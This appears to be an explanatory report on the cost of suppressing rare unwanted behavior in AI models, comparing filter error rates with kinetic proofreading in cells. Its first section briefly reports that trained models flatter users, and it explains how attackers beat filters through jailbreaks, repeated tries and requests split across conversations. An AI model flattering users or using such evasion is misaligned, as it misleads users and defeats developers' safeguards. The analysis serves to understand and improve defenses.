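# The cost of reliably suppressing unwanted behavior in trained AI systems

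## What does it mean to suppress a behavior reliably, and what can that cost?

AI language models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions, write computer code and increasingly carry out tasks for users. Their developers want them to help with nearly everything except a short list of things, such as giving instructions for chemical weapons or deceiving the user. Unwanted behavior is any output or action that the developer has decided the system should not produce. Suppressing it reliably means making it very rare, even when some users work hard to bring it about. Doing this takes computing power, makes the system less capable and leads it to refuse some harmless requests. These drawbacks may grow slowly or very fast as failures become rarer.

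### Where unwanted behavior comes from, and where developers can act

A language model learns its behavior through training rather than from rules written by a programmer. The model is a large network of simple processing units, and during training an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between them when the model makes mistakes. In the first stage, called pre-training, the model learns from an immense collection of internet text and picks up whatever helps it predict that text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the field for policymakers, gives the example of a model that has learned from virology papers, which may make it better at helping both a student and somebody with bad intentions.

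In post-training, developers show a model good answers and reward outputs that human raters like. Ratings measure good conduct imperfectly, and models trained on them sometimes flatter users instead of correcting their mistakes. Training also covers only some of the situations a model will meet. Researchers have found, for instance, that chatbots are more likely to take harmful actions in languages that are scarce in their training data.

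Developers can act on the training data, on the model's training, or through filters around the finished model.

Data filtering removes dangerous material before the model learns from it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers filtered out a body of knowledge that served as a proxy for biological threats. A word search cleared most documents, and a small classifier (a program that sorts items into categories) checked only those the search had flagged. The classifier used an estimated 0.83% as much computation as training the model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrow behaviors, and whether a document counts as harmful often depends on context. Material with both good and bad uses is especially hard to filter. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) acknowledges this difficulty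 but still judges data filtering the safer option because later safeguards are so weak.

In refusal training, developers use examples or rewards to teach the model itself to decline harmful requests. They can also write jailbreaks, inputs designed to make a model produce what it was trained or filtered not to produce, and train the model to withstand them. This training needs specific examples of failure, so attackers who find something new still succeed. One initiative collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models from the public, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

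A safety filter is a separate classifier that blocks requests or answers it scores as harmful, without changing the model itself. Developers often combine filters with training because one layer may catch what another misses.

### Misses, false refusals and the threshold between them

A safeguard can fail by missing unwanted behavior or by refusing harmless requests. The miss rate is the share of cases calling for suppression in which the unwanted behavior still occurs. A false refusal is a harmless request that the system mistakenly refuses, blocks or sends to a weaker model. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) expresses the false refusal rate as the probability of a refusal given a benign prompt, and the miss rate as the probability of an unsafe output given a toxic one. The two rates are measured on different sets of requests, so a model that refuses many harmless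 requests may still produce unsafe outputs for many toxic ones.

Within a single filter, though, misses and false refusals are linked. The filter scores each request or answer and treats it as harmful if the score is above a threshold set by the developer. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false refusals. At the extreme, a filter that blocks everything has a miss rate of zero. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes the same point about software that monitors computer networks for break-ins, which would catch every break-in if it flagged every event. A miss rate therefore means little without the false refusal rate at the same threshold.

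Moving the filter's threshold costs the developer almost nothing, since it only trades one kind of error for the other. Reducing both kinds of error requires a better filter, which may mean better training data, a larger classifier or a second check. These improvements account for most of the engineering and computing expense.

How useful a filter's alarms are also depends on the base rate, the share of requests that are harmful. Suppose 100 out of a million requests are harmful, and a filter catches 99% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest.

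| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 99 | about 1,000 | about 1,100 |
| Let through | 1 | about 998,900 | about 998,900 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Of roughly 1,100 alarms, about 1,000 are false. The general rule, which follows from Bayes' theorem, is that the share of alarms that are real equals

bd / (bd + (1 − b)f),

where b is the base rate, d the share of harmful requests that the filter catches and f the share of harmless ones that it flags. With the numbers above this comes to 9%. Catching all 100 harmful requests instead of 99 hardly moves it. Cutting false flags tenfold, to 0.01%, brings it to about 50%.

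Axelsson's example was a small computer installation that logs a million records a day, 20 of them left by intruders. If a detector caught every intrusion but also flagged one in 1,000 harmless records, only about 2% of its alarms would be real. He concluded that the false alarm rate limits such a system more than the detection rate does, because a security officer soon learns to ignore alarms that are usually false. When an AI filter blocks automatically, no officer reviews its alarms, and users bear the consequences of its errors.

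The 0.1% in the example is a realistic setting. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes filters built at the AI company Anthropic, with thresholds set to flag 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chats. The base rate of 100 in a million is only an assumption. It matters a good deal to anyone who has to act on the alarms, but it doesn't change the chance that someone with a harmless question will be blocked, which is 1 in 1,000 whatever other people are asking.

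### Why small rates matter

Even error rates this low produce many errors when traffic is heavy. ChatGPT users were sending about 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, according to the United Nations University page *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. If each message counted as one request and the example's figures held for that traffic, the filter would wrongly flag about 2.5 million harmless messages a day and miss about 2,500 harmful ones.

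Attackers can also create their own scale by trying again. If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

A miss rate of 1 in 10,000 gives an attacker with 10,000 tries a 63% chance of at least one success. Cutting the miss rate to 1 in 100,000 lowers that chance to about 10%, and another tenfold cut lowers it to about 1%. But an attacker can cancel each tenfold cut by making ten times as many tries. Because software makes repetition easy, a miss rate that would be excellent for a human clerk may be poor for a deployed model.

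The formula assumes that every try has the same chance, and real requests differ. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured this by sampling many answers to the same query and counting how often the unwanted behavior appeared. Many queries that a model nearly always refused turned out to have a small chance of working. With a different probability for each query, the formula becomes

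1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ),

or 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ) for short, and much of the risk frequently sits in the few queries with the highest values.

An average miss rate can hide failures that are concentrated in a few queries. Suppose every harmful query works 1 time in 10,000 on one model, while on another, 1 query in 10,000 works every time and the rest never work. The two models have the same average miss rate and the same chance that 10,000 varied queries will produce a success. But an attacker who finds the working query for the second model can reuse it at will and share it with others. These calculations also leave out the developer's response. A developer who is watching for thousands of suspicious requests from one account may close the account long before the 10,000th.

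### The costs

People in the field have long discussed the price of making models behave under the name "alignment tax". Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, split it into three parts in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022): performance taxes, which are losses of ability compared with an unaligned model; development taxes, meaning researchers' time, computing and payments for human feedback; and time-to-deployment taxes, the delay before a trained model is fit for release. For the question of rare failures a somewhat finer list is useful:

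- Training compute, including the work of filtering the data. The developer pays this once per model, however many people use it.
- Compute per answer, for filters and for any extra checking or reasoning. This grows with every request. An earlier version of Anthropic's filters added 23% to the computing needed, as Cunningham and colleagues recount.
- Lost ability, where safety training or the removal of knowledge makes a model worse at legitimate work.
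- False refusals, which users pay in blocked or weakened answers.
- Delay before release. Leike put the post-training of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, at about nine months, and thought that by the end of 2022 the same work took about three.
- Testing. Evaluation sets usually hold hundreds to thousands of queries, as Jones and colleagues point out, far too few to reveal a failure that occurs once in a million.

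Some of these costs can be converted into others. Leike proposed measuring a safer model's loss of performance on a task by how much extra computing per answer would restore it. If the model has to produce two answers every time and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. This conversion doesn't work for false refusals, because extra computing doesn't help a user whose request the filter has blocked.

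The tax can also be negative. Leike reported that people on average preferred the answers of a small model trained to follow instructions over those of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size. But that gain came from making the model helpful, and Leike noted that the comparison left out content restrictions, which may add to the tax. The result is therefore weak evidence that making an already rare failure rarer won't reduce performance. Leike thought even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market.

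### What "steep" means

These costs come in different units, so it is useful to compare how each one grows with every tenfold cut in the error rate, from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, then to 1 in 10,000, and so on. Engineers call each cut "adding a nine", because the success rate goes from 99% to 99.9% to 99.99%. Cost can follow three patterns as the error rate falls.

The cost of suppressing a behavior may rise by a fixed amount each time the error rate falls tenfold. Cost then grows with the logarithm of 1/e, where e is the error rate, and very low rates remain practical. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving from 2017 to 2022, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that progress there followed this pattern: "Every single nine is a constant amount of work." A nine is a step such as going from 99% to 99.9% reliability. He loosely recalled that about five years of work added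 two or three nines.

The cost may instead rise by a fixed multiple with each tenfold cut in the error rate. It then follows a power law, proportional to 1/e^k, where e is the error rate and k is a constant, and each tenfold cut multiplies the cost by 10^k. *Embracing Risk*, a chapter in Google's handbook on running online services, warns that an improvement in reliability may cost 100 times as much as the one before. If every tenfold cut did this, k would be about 2. A system that costs 10 units at an error rate of 1 in 100 would, at 1 in 100,000, cost 40 units if each tenfold cut adds 10, 270 if each triples the cost, and 10 million if each multiplies it by 100. Karpathy's remark and Google's are both practitioners' impressions, unsupported by a measured curve, and neither is about suppressing unwanted behavior in a language model.

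The remaining possibility is a floor, an error rate that no amount of spending on the same design can get below. Suppose a thief asks in one conversation how to reach the ignition switch of an old car and in another which wires to connect. The car's owner might ask either question. A filter that reads one conversation at a time cannot tell the thief from the owner, and making it larger does not help. To stop the thief, the developer can block owners as well or change the design, for instance by monitoring a user's conversations together.

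Judging how steeply the cost of suppression rises as the miss rate falls requires holding the false refusal rate fixed. Otherwise a developer could easily reach any miss rate by lowering the threshold, even to the point of blocking everyone, and a steep cost would look flat because it fell on users as false refusals.

Even if each additional nine of reliability costs the same, the next one may not be worth adding. Google's engineers give the example of a service with $1 million in revenue, for which going from 99.9% to 99.99% availability is worth $900. By the same arithmetic, the following nine is worth $90, so a constant cost per nine eventually exceeds the benefit. The calculation treats every failed request as equally bad and fairly cheap. When the request is for help with a weapon, a single failure might matter more than all the revenue, and the developer may want nines that no ordinary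 online service would pay for.

Living cells face a similar problem, because they must act on the right molecule and leave nearly identical wrong ones alone. *Kinetic Proofreading Can Enhance Specificity in a Nonenzymatic DNA Strand Displacement Network* (2024) gives their error rates as about 1 in 10,000 in making proteins and 1 in a billion in copying DNA. Cells achieve these rates partly through kinetic proofreading, which uses energy to test a molecule more than once. *Trade-offs and thermodynamics of energy-relay proofreading* (2024) recounts the trade-offs physicists have derived between error rate, speed and energy use for this machinery, so the energy and time needed for very low error rates can be calculated.

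## How do cells make fewer errors than molecular binding alone allows?

A cell builds a protein by joining amino acids in the order its genes specify. The ribosome, the molecular machine that joins them, reads the genetic message three letters at a time. For each triplet, a carrier molecule called a transfer RNA (tRNA) brings the matching amino acid. Carriers with other amino acids also enter the site, and some fit almost as well. In *Many will enter, few will win*, Koslover, Lin and Phillips (2025) estimate that the binding of right and nearly right carriers differs by about one or two hydrogen bonds, which are weak attractions between molecules. They estimate that sorting by binding alone would put a wrong amino acid in more than 5% of positions, over 500 times the real rate of about 1 in 10,000.

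The difference matters because proteins are long. If each amino acid has an error rate of e, a protein of 300 amino acids has no errors with probability (1 − e)^300. For half of the copies to be perfect, e must be about 0.2%. At an error rate of 5%, only about one copy in 5 million would be perfect, while at 1 in 10,000, about 97% are.

DNA copying makes one error in a billion letters. Sources disagree on how accurate binding alone would be. Li and Chou (2024), in *Reliable ligand discrimination in stochastic multistep kinetic proofreading*, estimate one error in 1,000; Cao and Liang (2024), in *Stochastic thermodynamics for biological functions*, estimate one in 10,000; and Zhang and Ouyang (2021), in *Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics in Biochemical Systems and Its Application*, estimate between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. Even the lowest of these error rates is 10,000 times higher than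 the actual rate. Several mechanisms together, rather than a single proofreading step, close this gap. The copying enzyme can cut out a letter it has just added, and other enzymes repair mismatches afterwards.

### The limit on sorting by binding

Suppose that right and wrong molecules are equally common and arrive at an empty binding site at the same rate a. Right molecules leave at rate r and wrong ones at the faster rate w. Let P₀ be the share of time the site is empty, and P_R and P_W the shares of time it holds a right or a wrong molecule. At equilibrium, arrivals and departures balance for each kind:

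aP₀ = rP_R and aP₀ = wP_W.

It follows that P_W/P_R = r/w. The site holds wrong molecules less tightly, by an energy Δ, so thermal jostling shakes them loose exp(Δ/kT) times as often. Here T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which makes kT the typical energy of the jostling. The ratio of wrong to right molecules in the site is then

f₀ = exp(−Δ/kT).

The lowest error rate that simple binding can reach is f₀. If the site turns whatever it holds into product too quickly, wrong molecules don't have time to leave and the error rate is higher.

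An error rate of 1 in 100 requires an energy difference of 4.6 kT, and each further tenfold reduction requires another 2.3 kT. One error in a billion would require nearly 21 kT. Because the error rate depends exponentially on the energy difference, a small change in the assumed energy changes the estimated rate a lot, which helps explain why the estimates for DNA differ so much. Binding both molecules more tightly wouldn't reduce errors, because only the difference between their binding energies matters, and for some pairs it is small. The amino acids valine and isoleucine, for example, differ by one carbon atom and its two hydrogens.

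The error rate rises in proportion to the number of wrong molecules for every right one. Koslover and colleagues assume four nearly right carriers for every right one and a difference of 4 kT, which gives an error rate of 4 × exp(−4), or about 7%.

### A second test of the same difference

John Hopfield's *Kinetic Proofreading* (1974) showed that a cell can do better by testing the same small energy difference twice, provided that it spends energy in between. Jacques Ninio independently published a scheme in 1975 with the same mathematics and a slightly different arrangement of reactions. In a ribosome, Hopfield's scheme runs as follows:

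1. Binding: a tRNA enters the empty site. It may leave again, and wrong ones tend to leave sooner.
2. Spending energy: if the tRNA is still there, a helper protein splits a molecule of GTP, one of the cell's fuels. This moves the ribosome and the tRNA into a high-energy state. The reaction releases so much energy that it almost never runs backwards. In the simplest version it happens at the same rate for right and wrong tRNAs.
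3. A second chance to fall off: the tRNA can now drop out by a different route, and would have to start again from binding. Wrong ones again drop out faster.
4. Acceptance: if the tRNA stays, the ribosome joins its amino acid to the growing protein for good.

Suppose f₀ is 1 in 100. Binding then lets one wrong tRNA into the high-energy state for every 100 right ones. From there, wrong tRNAs drop out 100 times as fast as right ones. If dropping out is much faster than acceptance for both kinds, a wrong tRNA in this state is 100 times less likely than a right one to reach acceptance. The overall error rate is therefore f₀², or 1 in 10,000.

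Repeating a test with the same discriminating power helps so much because the errors come from random thermal motion. A wrong molecule that stayed bound through one test by chance is no more likely than any other wrong molecule to stay bound through the next. If some wrong molecules had a lasting feature that let them through every time, repeating the test would not remove them.

Each further proofreading step multiplies the error by f₀ again. Cao and Liang give the limit for n steps as

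f₀^(n+1) = exp(−(n + 1)Δ/kT).

With f₀ at 1 in 100, two proofreading steps could reduce errors to one in a million, and three could reduce them to one in 100 million. If the steps differ in how well they discriminate, the lowest possible error rate is the product of their separate error factors.

### Why the scheme fails without energy

Without an energy supply, molecules could enter the ribosome through the second exit, reaching the final state straight from the surrounding fluid and skipping the first test. At equilibrium, how often the site holds a molecule in a given state depends on the energy of that state, however the molecule got there, so the ratio of wrong to right molecules would again be f₀, no matter how many intermediate states the cell added. Splitting fuel keeps the molecules moving round the cycle in one direction, so nearly all of them pass both tests in order.

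Zhang and Ouyang give a formula for the lowest error rate that one proofreading step can reach with a given supply of energy:

f_min = f₀ × [(1 + √(γf₀)) / (√γ + √f₀)]².

γ measures how strongly the fuel drives the cycle. It is the product of the forward reaction rates divided by the product of the backward rates, and the energy from one fuel molecule equals kT ln γ. With no drive, γ is 1, the bracket equals 1 and the error stays at f₀. As γ grows, the error approaches f₀².

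If f₀ is 1 in 100, a fuel that supplies 4.6 kT lowers the error to about 1 in 2,600. Zhang and Ouyang put the energy from splitting one molecule of ATP, the cell's most common fuel, at about 12 kT, which is enough to lower the error to about 1 in 9,500. A single fuel molecule per cycle can therefore provide most of the possible gain. The formula assumes that all the other reaction rates are set to maximize accuracy, however slow this makes the process.

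### Evidence from an enzyme and from synthetic DNA

An enzyme that proofreads in this way should waste fuel on wrong molecules. In *Direct experimental evidence for kinetic proofreading in amino acylation of tRNAIle*, Hopfield, Yamane and colleagues (1976) looked for this waste in the bacterial enzyme that loads isoleucine onto its tRNA. Without proofreading, the enzyme would use one ATP for each tRNA it loaded, whether with isoleucine or with the wrong amino acid, valine. If it did proofread, it would use many more for each tRNA loaded with valine, because each attempt would use an ATP and the enzyme would discard nearly all of the products.

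The enzyme can also strip an amino acid from a loaded tRNA, and reloading the tRNA would have raised the ATP count, so the experimenters added a protein that binds to loaded tRNAs and shields them. They counted 1.5 ATP molecules per tRNA loaded with isoleucine and 270 per tRNA loaded with valine. The enzyme had discarded 269 of every 270 wrong intermediates, but also a third of the right ones.

Proofreading cut the error by a factor of 180 (270 divided by 1.5). Earlier measurements had found that the enzyme's initial selection favors isoleucine by a factor of about 100. Together the two steps give about one error in 18,000 when both amino acids are equally common. Proofreading was roughly as discriminating as the initial selection, much as the theory predicts.

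*Kinetic Proofreading at Single Molecular Level*, a later study of the same reaction, notes that Hopfield's original scheme has proved inadequate for several biosynthetic processes, and that other correction mechanisms explain some of them better.

Researchers can test the principle without evolved enzymes by building a system from scratch. *Kinetic Proofreading Can Enhance Specificity in a Nonenzymatic DNA Strand Displacement Network* describes what appears to be the first such system, made only of short DNA strands. A template strand helps two other strands pair up. One of these two strands comes in a right version and two wrong versions. The wrong versions each have a single mismatched base where the strand first attaches to the template.

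At first, a blocking strand covers the candidate and keeps it from pairing. The template attaches to the candidate and pushes the blocker off, which happens more readily for the right version. The candidate can then join its partner to form the product, or a "proofreader" strand can pull it off the template and turn it into waste. The proofreader removes wrong candidates faster because they bind to the template more weakly. A large surplus of proofreader strands is the fuel.

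The researchers ran the right and wrong versions in separate wells and measured the product after three days. Without a proofreader, the right version yielded 0.87 times as much product as one wrong version and 0.92 times as much as the other, because the wrong versions reacted more slowly but eventually caught up. With the best proofreader, the ratios rose to 3.0 and 4.2, increasing by factors of about 3.4 and 4.6, which the paper rounds to four- to fivefold. The right version also yielded much more product than the wrong ones when all three competed in one mixture.

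A version of the proofreader that bound its target more weakly brought no effective improvement, probably because it worked too slowly to reject wrong candidates before they formed product. Even the best ratios are far smaller than those in cells, so the experiment supports the principle but doesn't show that very low error rates are easy to engineer. In Hopfield's scheme, rejected molecules return to the surrounding fluid and can enter the reaction again, while in this experiment they become permanent waste.

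### The price in discarded right molecules

A checking step has to give right molecules a chance to fall off too, so it always loses some of them. How many it loses depends on how hard the cell pushes for accuracy. Let s be the rate at which right molecules drop out at the proofreading step, divided by the rate at which they are accepted. The step then keeps a share 1/(1 + s) of the right molecules. If both tests discriminate equally and the two kinds of molecule are equally common, the model of Koslover and colleagues gives an error rate of

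f = f₀(1 + s) / (1 + s/f₀).

This holds when the fuel-burning step is slow enough for binding to settle first. With f₀ at 1 in 100, discarding 9% of the right molecules lowers the error to 1 in 1,000. Discarding half of them gives about 1 in 5,000, and discarding 91% gives 1 in 9,100. A single proofreading step has a floor of 1 in 10,000, and getting close to it requires discarding nearly all of the right molecules.

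The cell needs more stages of checking to lower the error rate further. Suppose each stage passes half of the right molecules and 0.5% of the wrong ones. Starting from equal numbers, two stages pass 25% of the right molecules and 0.0025% of the wrong ones. The error rate is then 1 in 10,000, but the cell has rejected three quarters of the right molecules and needs four attempts on average to accept one.

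With m stages, the error rate is e = (1/100)^m and the number of attempts per accepted right molecule is A = 2^m. Solving the first equation for m and putting the result into the second gives

A = (1/e)^(log 2 / log 100) ≈ (1/e)^0.15.

The number of attempts grows as a small power of the reduction in error. Each tenfold cut in the error rate multiplies the attempts by only about 1.4, whereas Google's engineers warned of a possible hundredfold rise in cost. If each stage keeps a share p of the right molecules and a share q of the wrong ones, the exponent is ln(1/p) / ln(p/q). The stages in this table all favor right molecules over wrong ones by a factor of 100, but they require very different numbers of attempts.

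| Right molecules kept per stage | Wrong molecules passed per stage | Exponent | Attempts at 1 error in 10,000 | Attempts at 1 error in 100 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 0.9% | 0.02 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 0.5% | 0.15 | 4 | 16 |
| 10% | 0.1% | 0.50 | 100 | 10,000 |

So how steeply the time and energy required rise depends heavily on how many correct molecules each stage rejects. An attempt that ends at the binding stage takes some time but uses no fuel, so the cell uses less energy than the number of attempts suggests.

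Freter and Savageau (1980), in *Proofreading Systems of Multiple Stages for Improved Accuracy of Biological Discrimination*, derived the same multiplication of costs in a more general form. They define a stage's cost C as the number of molecules it discards for each one it passes. Two stages with costs C₁ and C₂ together discard (C₁ + 1)(C₂ + 1) − 1 molecules per finished product. For the stages that keep half, ignoring the few wrong molecules, this is 2 × 2 − 1 = 3 discarded per finished product, which matches the four attempts above. They also found that the total depends on how a cell distributes proofreading across the stages, and that for any given accuracy there is a distribution that discards the fewest molecules.

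Ribosomes appear to keep nearly all of the correct tRNAs. From published reaction rates, Koslover and colleagues estimate that a ribosome wastes only about 0.1 GTP for each amino acid it adds. Most wrong tRNAs are rejected at binding, before any GTP is used, so over 90% of those that reach the GTP-consuming step are correct. The second test also distinguishes correct from wrong tRNAs much better than the first, with an energy difference of about 8 kT instead of 4, so it can remove most of the remaining wrong tRNAs without losing many correct ones.

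The ribosome is also far less accurate than it could be, with an error rate about ten times the minimum in this model. Freter and Savageau had drawn a similar conclusion from data on the enzymes that load tRNAs. In their view, cells settle at the level of accuracy where the energy that further proofreading would use balances the energy that errors waste.

### When stricter checking misses the target

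When a ribosome loses a correct tRNA, the delay is short because another soon arrives. T cells, which are part of the immune system, have fewer chances to recognize the right molecule. They inspect protein fragments on the surfaces of other cells, and must respond to those from a virus or a mutated protein while ignoring the body's normal fragments, which may be far more numerous and differ by only one amino acid.

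In 1995 Timothy McKeithan proposed that T cells do this by kinetic proofreading. When a fragment binds to a receptor on the T cell, it sets off a series of chemical changes, and the receptor sends its signal only after the series is complete. A fragment that falls off too early resets the process to the beginning (Britain et al., 2022). A normal fragment can bind and still cause no response, because it rarely stays long enough.

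Li and Chou describe the trade-off with two quantities. Sensitivity is the share of true targets that trigger a response, and specificity is the share of harmless fragments that don't. If the series of changes takes a time τ, and true targets fall off at rate k and harmless fragments at the faster rate k′, then for a single binding

sensitivity = exp(−kτ) and specificity = 1 − exp(−k′τ).

Suppose that harmless fragments fall off twice as fast as true targets. If the series takes as long as the average true target stays bound, 37% of true targets and 14% of harmless fragments trigger a response. If it takes five times as long, those figures drop to 0.7% and about 0.005%. The receptor is then nearly 150 times as likely to respond to a true target as to a harmless fragment, but it misses more than 99% of true targets.

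Repeated binding can recover much of the lost sensitivity. According to Li and Chou's formulas, if a fragment binds 500 times during one contact between the cells, the longer series detects 97% of true targets and responds to only about 2% of harmless fragments. But the contact has to last long enough for that many bindings. If it ends early, a strict T cell can miss a real threat.

Adding steps has a similar effect. *The discriminatory power of the T cell receptor* gives the share of bound receptors that complete N steps as (1 + k/h)^−N, where k is the rate at which the target falls off and h is the rate at which the receptor moves to the next step. If the two rates are equal, each step loses half of the true targets, as in the worked example with two stages. After ten steps, only about 1 bound receptor in 1,000 is signaling. With thousands of targets present, some receptors would still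 signal, but a single target would probably go unnoticed.

Extra steps do not always make up for a small difference in binding. Modeling in *Progressive enhancement of kinetic proofreading in T cell antigen discrimination* suggests that 11 steps could pick out one true target among 1,000 harmless fragments, with an error rate below 1 in 1,000, if the true target stayed bound six times as long as the harmless ones. In the same model, 11 steps would not be enough if it stayed bound only twice as long, even with equal numbers of true targets and harmless fragments.

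Real T cells seem to do better than this simple scheme allows. *Modulation of antigen discrimination by duration of immune contacts* cites experiments in which they are highly specific and also detect very small numbers of true targets. Kinetic proofreading may be part of the explanation, but probably not all of it.

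## Does greater accuracy always cost a molecular machine speed and energy?

A proofreading step uses fuel and takes time. In the standard models, a molecular machine close to the lowest error rate its design can reach becomes slower or uses more energy as it becomes more accurate. Further from that minimum, the extra time and energy can be very small, and where mistakes themselves cause long delays, proofreading can save time overall.

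### The case for a trade-off

How speed affects accuracy depends on how a machine distinguishes right molecules from wrong ones. If wrong molecules bind less tightly, the machine is most accurate when it runs slowly, because the wrong ones need time to fall off. If right molecules enter faster instead, running slowly makes the machine less accurate, because it gives wrong ones time to enter too. In 1979 Charles Bennett described a copying scheme that relies on this difference in entry speed. Rao and Peliti (2015) explain in *Thermodynamics of accuracy in kinetic proofreading* that such a scheme becomes more accurate the faster it runs, but also dissipates more free energy, which it cannot recover.

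In Hopfield's proofreading scheme, greater accuracy can require both more time and more energy. Rao and Peliti calculated what happens as the final step, in which the machine accepts a molecule for good, slows down, giving wrong molecules more chances to leave. Without proofreading, the error reaches its minimum as the final step slows to a halt. The time per product grows without limit, but the dissipation falls to zero. With proofreading, time and dissipation both grow without limit, because the machine keeps binding molecules, using fuel on them and discarding them, and hardly ever finishes a product.

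In 2012 Murugan, Huse and Leibler extended the theory to networks with many proofreading cycles. They found that even Hopfield's scheme has a regime, unnoticed in the original work, that combines high accuracy with high speed.

Greater accuracy can also make a molecular machine less robust. Liang and Bao (2026), in *A Universal Control Budget for First-Passage Kinetics*, proved that the number of checkpoints limits how well a proofreading machine can discriminate. If wrong molecules fall off k times as fast as right ones at each of m checkpoints, they take, on average, at most k^m times as long to finish. The closer a machine comes to this limit, the more its completion time depends on the concentration of the molecules it works on.

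### Why the last part of the improvement costs the most

When few molecules leave through the proofreading exit, raising the exit rate removes many wrong molecules and few right ones. Once nearly all of them leave that way, raising it further removes both in almost the same proportion. Suppose wrong molecules leave at 100 times the rate of right ones, and the machine rejects ten right ones for every one it accepts. Doubling both exit rates then removes nearly half of the right molecules that used to get through, and lowers the error rate by less than 5%.

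Yu, Kolomeisky and Igoshin (2022), in *The energy cost and optimal design of networks for biological discrimination*, worked out the least fuel that this kind of proofreading can use. Let e be the number of wrong products per right one, and f₀ the same ratio with binding alone. With one proofreading stage, the number of fuel molecules wasted per product is at least

C = (f₀² − e²) / [(1 + e)(e − f₀²)].

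At e = f₀ the cost is zero, since binding alone is enough. As e approaches the floor of f₀², the denominator approaches zero and the cost grows without limit. Yu and colleagues also derived the formula for several stages, assuming that each discarded molecule wastes the same amount of fuel whichever stage rejects it. With f₀ at 1 in 100, the two formulas give these minimum costs:

| Error rate | Fuel wasted per product, one stage | Fuel wasted per product, two stages |
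| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 1.0 | 0.15 |
| 1 in 9,000 | 9.0 | 0.21 |
| 1 in 9,900 | 99 | 0.22 |
| 1 in 100,000 | impossible | 1.1 |
| 1 in 900,000 | impossible | 375 |

In a one-stage machine, the first tenfold cut in errors takes about a tenth of a fuel molecule per product. Going from 1 error in 9,000 to 1 in 9,900, a 9% cut, takes 90 more molecules per product. A two-stage machine reaches the same error rate with about a fifth of a molecule per product. The error rate at which fuel use starts to rise steeply therefore depends on the machine's design.

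Better discrimination also reduces fuel use. If wrong molecules fell off 200 times as readily as right ones instead of 100 times, a single stage could reach 1 in 9,000 for about 0.3 fuel molecules per product instead of 9. Yu and colleagues found that each added stage saves less fuel than the last, while improving each stage continues to save fuel. They suggest this may be why machines with many proofreading stages are rare in nature. An extra stage also requires an enzyme to have another working part or another shape it can take.

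Time follows a similar curve. Chiuchiu, Mondal and Pigolotti (2022), in *Pareto optimal fronts of kinetic proofreading*, used a search algorithm to find the designs in which no one of speed, error and dissipation can improve without making another worse. Such a set of designs is known as a Pareto front. Let g be the gap between a machine's error rate and its floor, as a fraction of the floor. For a machine with n proofreading steps and a small g, they found that

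speed ∝ g^(n + 1) and dissipation per product ∝ g^(−n).

With one proofreading step, halving the gap between the error rate and its floor cuts the speed to a quarter and doubles the dissipation. With four steps, it cuts the speed to 1/32 and multiplies the dissipation by 16. But the four-step machine has a far lower floor, and it does better at any error rate that both machines can reach.

Rao and Peliti had reported the opposite, that extra cycles take more time and energy at the same error rate. The results probably differ because Rao and Peliti set most of the reaction rates to give the lowest possible error floor and then varied the final step, whereas Chiuchiu and colleagues looked for the best combination of rates at each error rate. An extra cycle saves time and energy only if the machine can retune the others to use it.

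A stronger fuel does not remove the lower limit either. In simulations by Chiuchiu and colleagues, raising the energy available from each fuel molecule from 12.5 to 25 kT improved the trade-offs considerably, but raising it further to 100 kT made no appreciable difference.

General thermodynamic laws set much weaker limits than these models. *Thermodynamic bounds and symmetries in first-passage problems of fluctuating currents* (2025) reviews an inequality for processes that end when a fluctuating quantity first reaches either a right or a wrong threshold. The inequality relates the average completion time, the rate of dissipation and the logarithm of the error probability. Because of the logarithm, the minimum energy rises by only a fixed amount with each tenfold cut in errors. Chiuchiu and colleagues note that copying enzymes usually operate far from such limits. The time and energy these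 enzymes need depend mostly on their particular reaction networks.

### How accurate real machines are

Yu and colleagues compared the proofreading fuel used by three real molecular machines with the theoretical minimum. T7 DNA polymerase, which copies the DNA of a virus that infects bacteria, makes about one error in 100 million letters and uses only 4.3% more proofreading fuel than the minimum for that error rate. In theory it could make about 100 times fewer errors, but it would waste about one fuel molecule for every letter it added, roughly doubling the energy needed to copy the DNA.

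The ribosome is much further from the minimum, apparently because it has to work fast. According to Koslover and colleagues, Banerjee, Kolomeisky and Igoshin concluded in 2017 that it works at close to its best speed and has a tenfold excess of errors as a result. According to Yu and colleagues, the ribosome could in theory reach its actual error rate with no proofreading at all if its final step were slow enough for binding to sort the molecules fully. With its other reaction rates unchanged, that step would have to be 700 times slower. Speeding up the earlier steps would not help much, since tRNAs already bind about as fast as they can drift to the ribosome.

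In the working ribosome, proofreading uses fuel and reduces errors about 20-fold. It makes the ribosome slower than an otherwise identical machine that proofreads less, but far faster than one that reaches the same accuracy through slow binding.

The enzyme that loads isoleucine, which Hopfield and colleagues tested in 1976, uses 2.6 times as much fuel for proofreading as it needs to. This excess raises its total energy use by less than 20%, because proofreading accounts for little of the total. Yu and colleagues again attribute the excess to speed, because a slower first reaction would let fewer wrong amino acids reach the proofreading stage but would also slow the whole enzyme.

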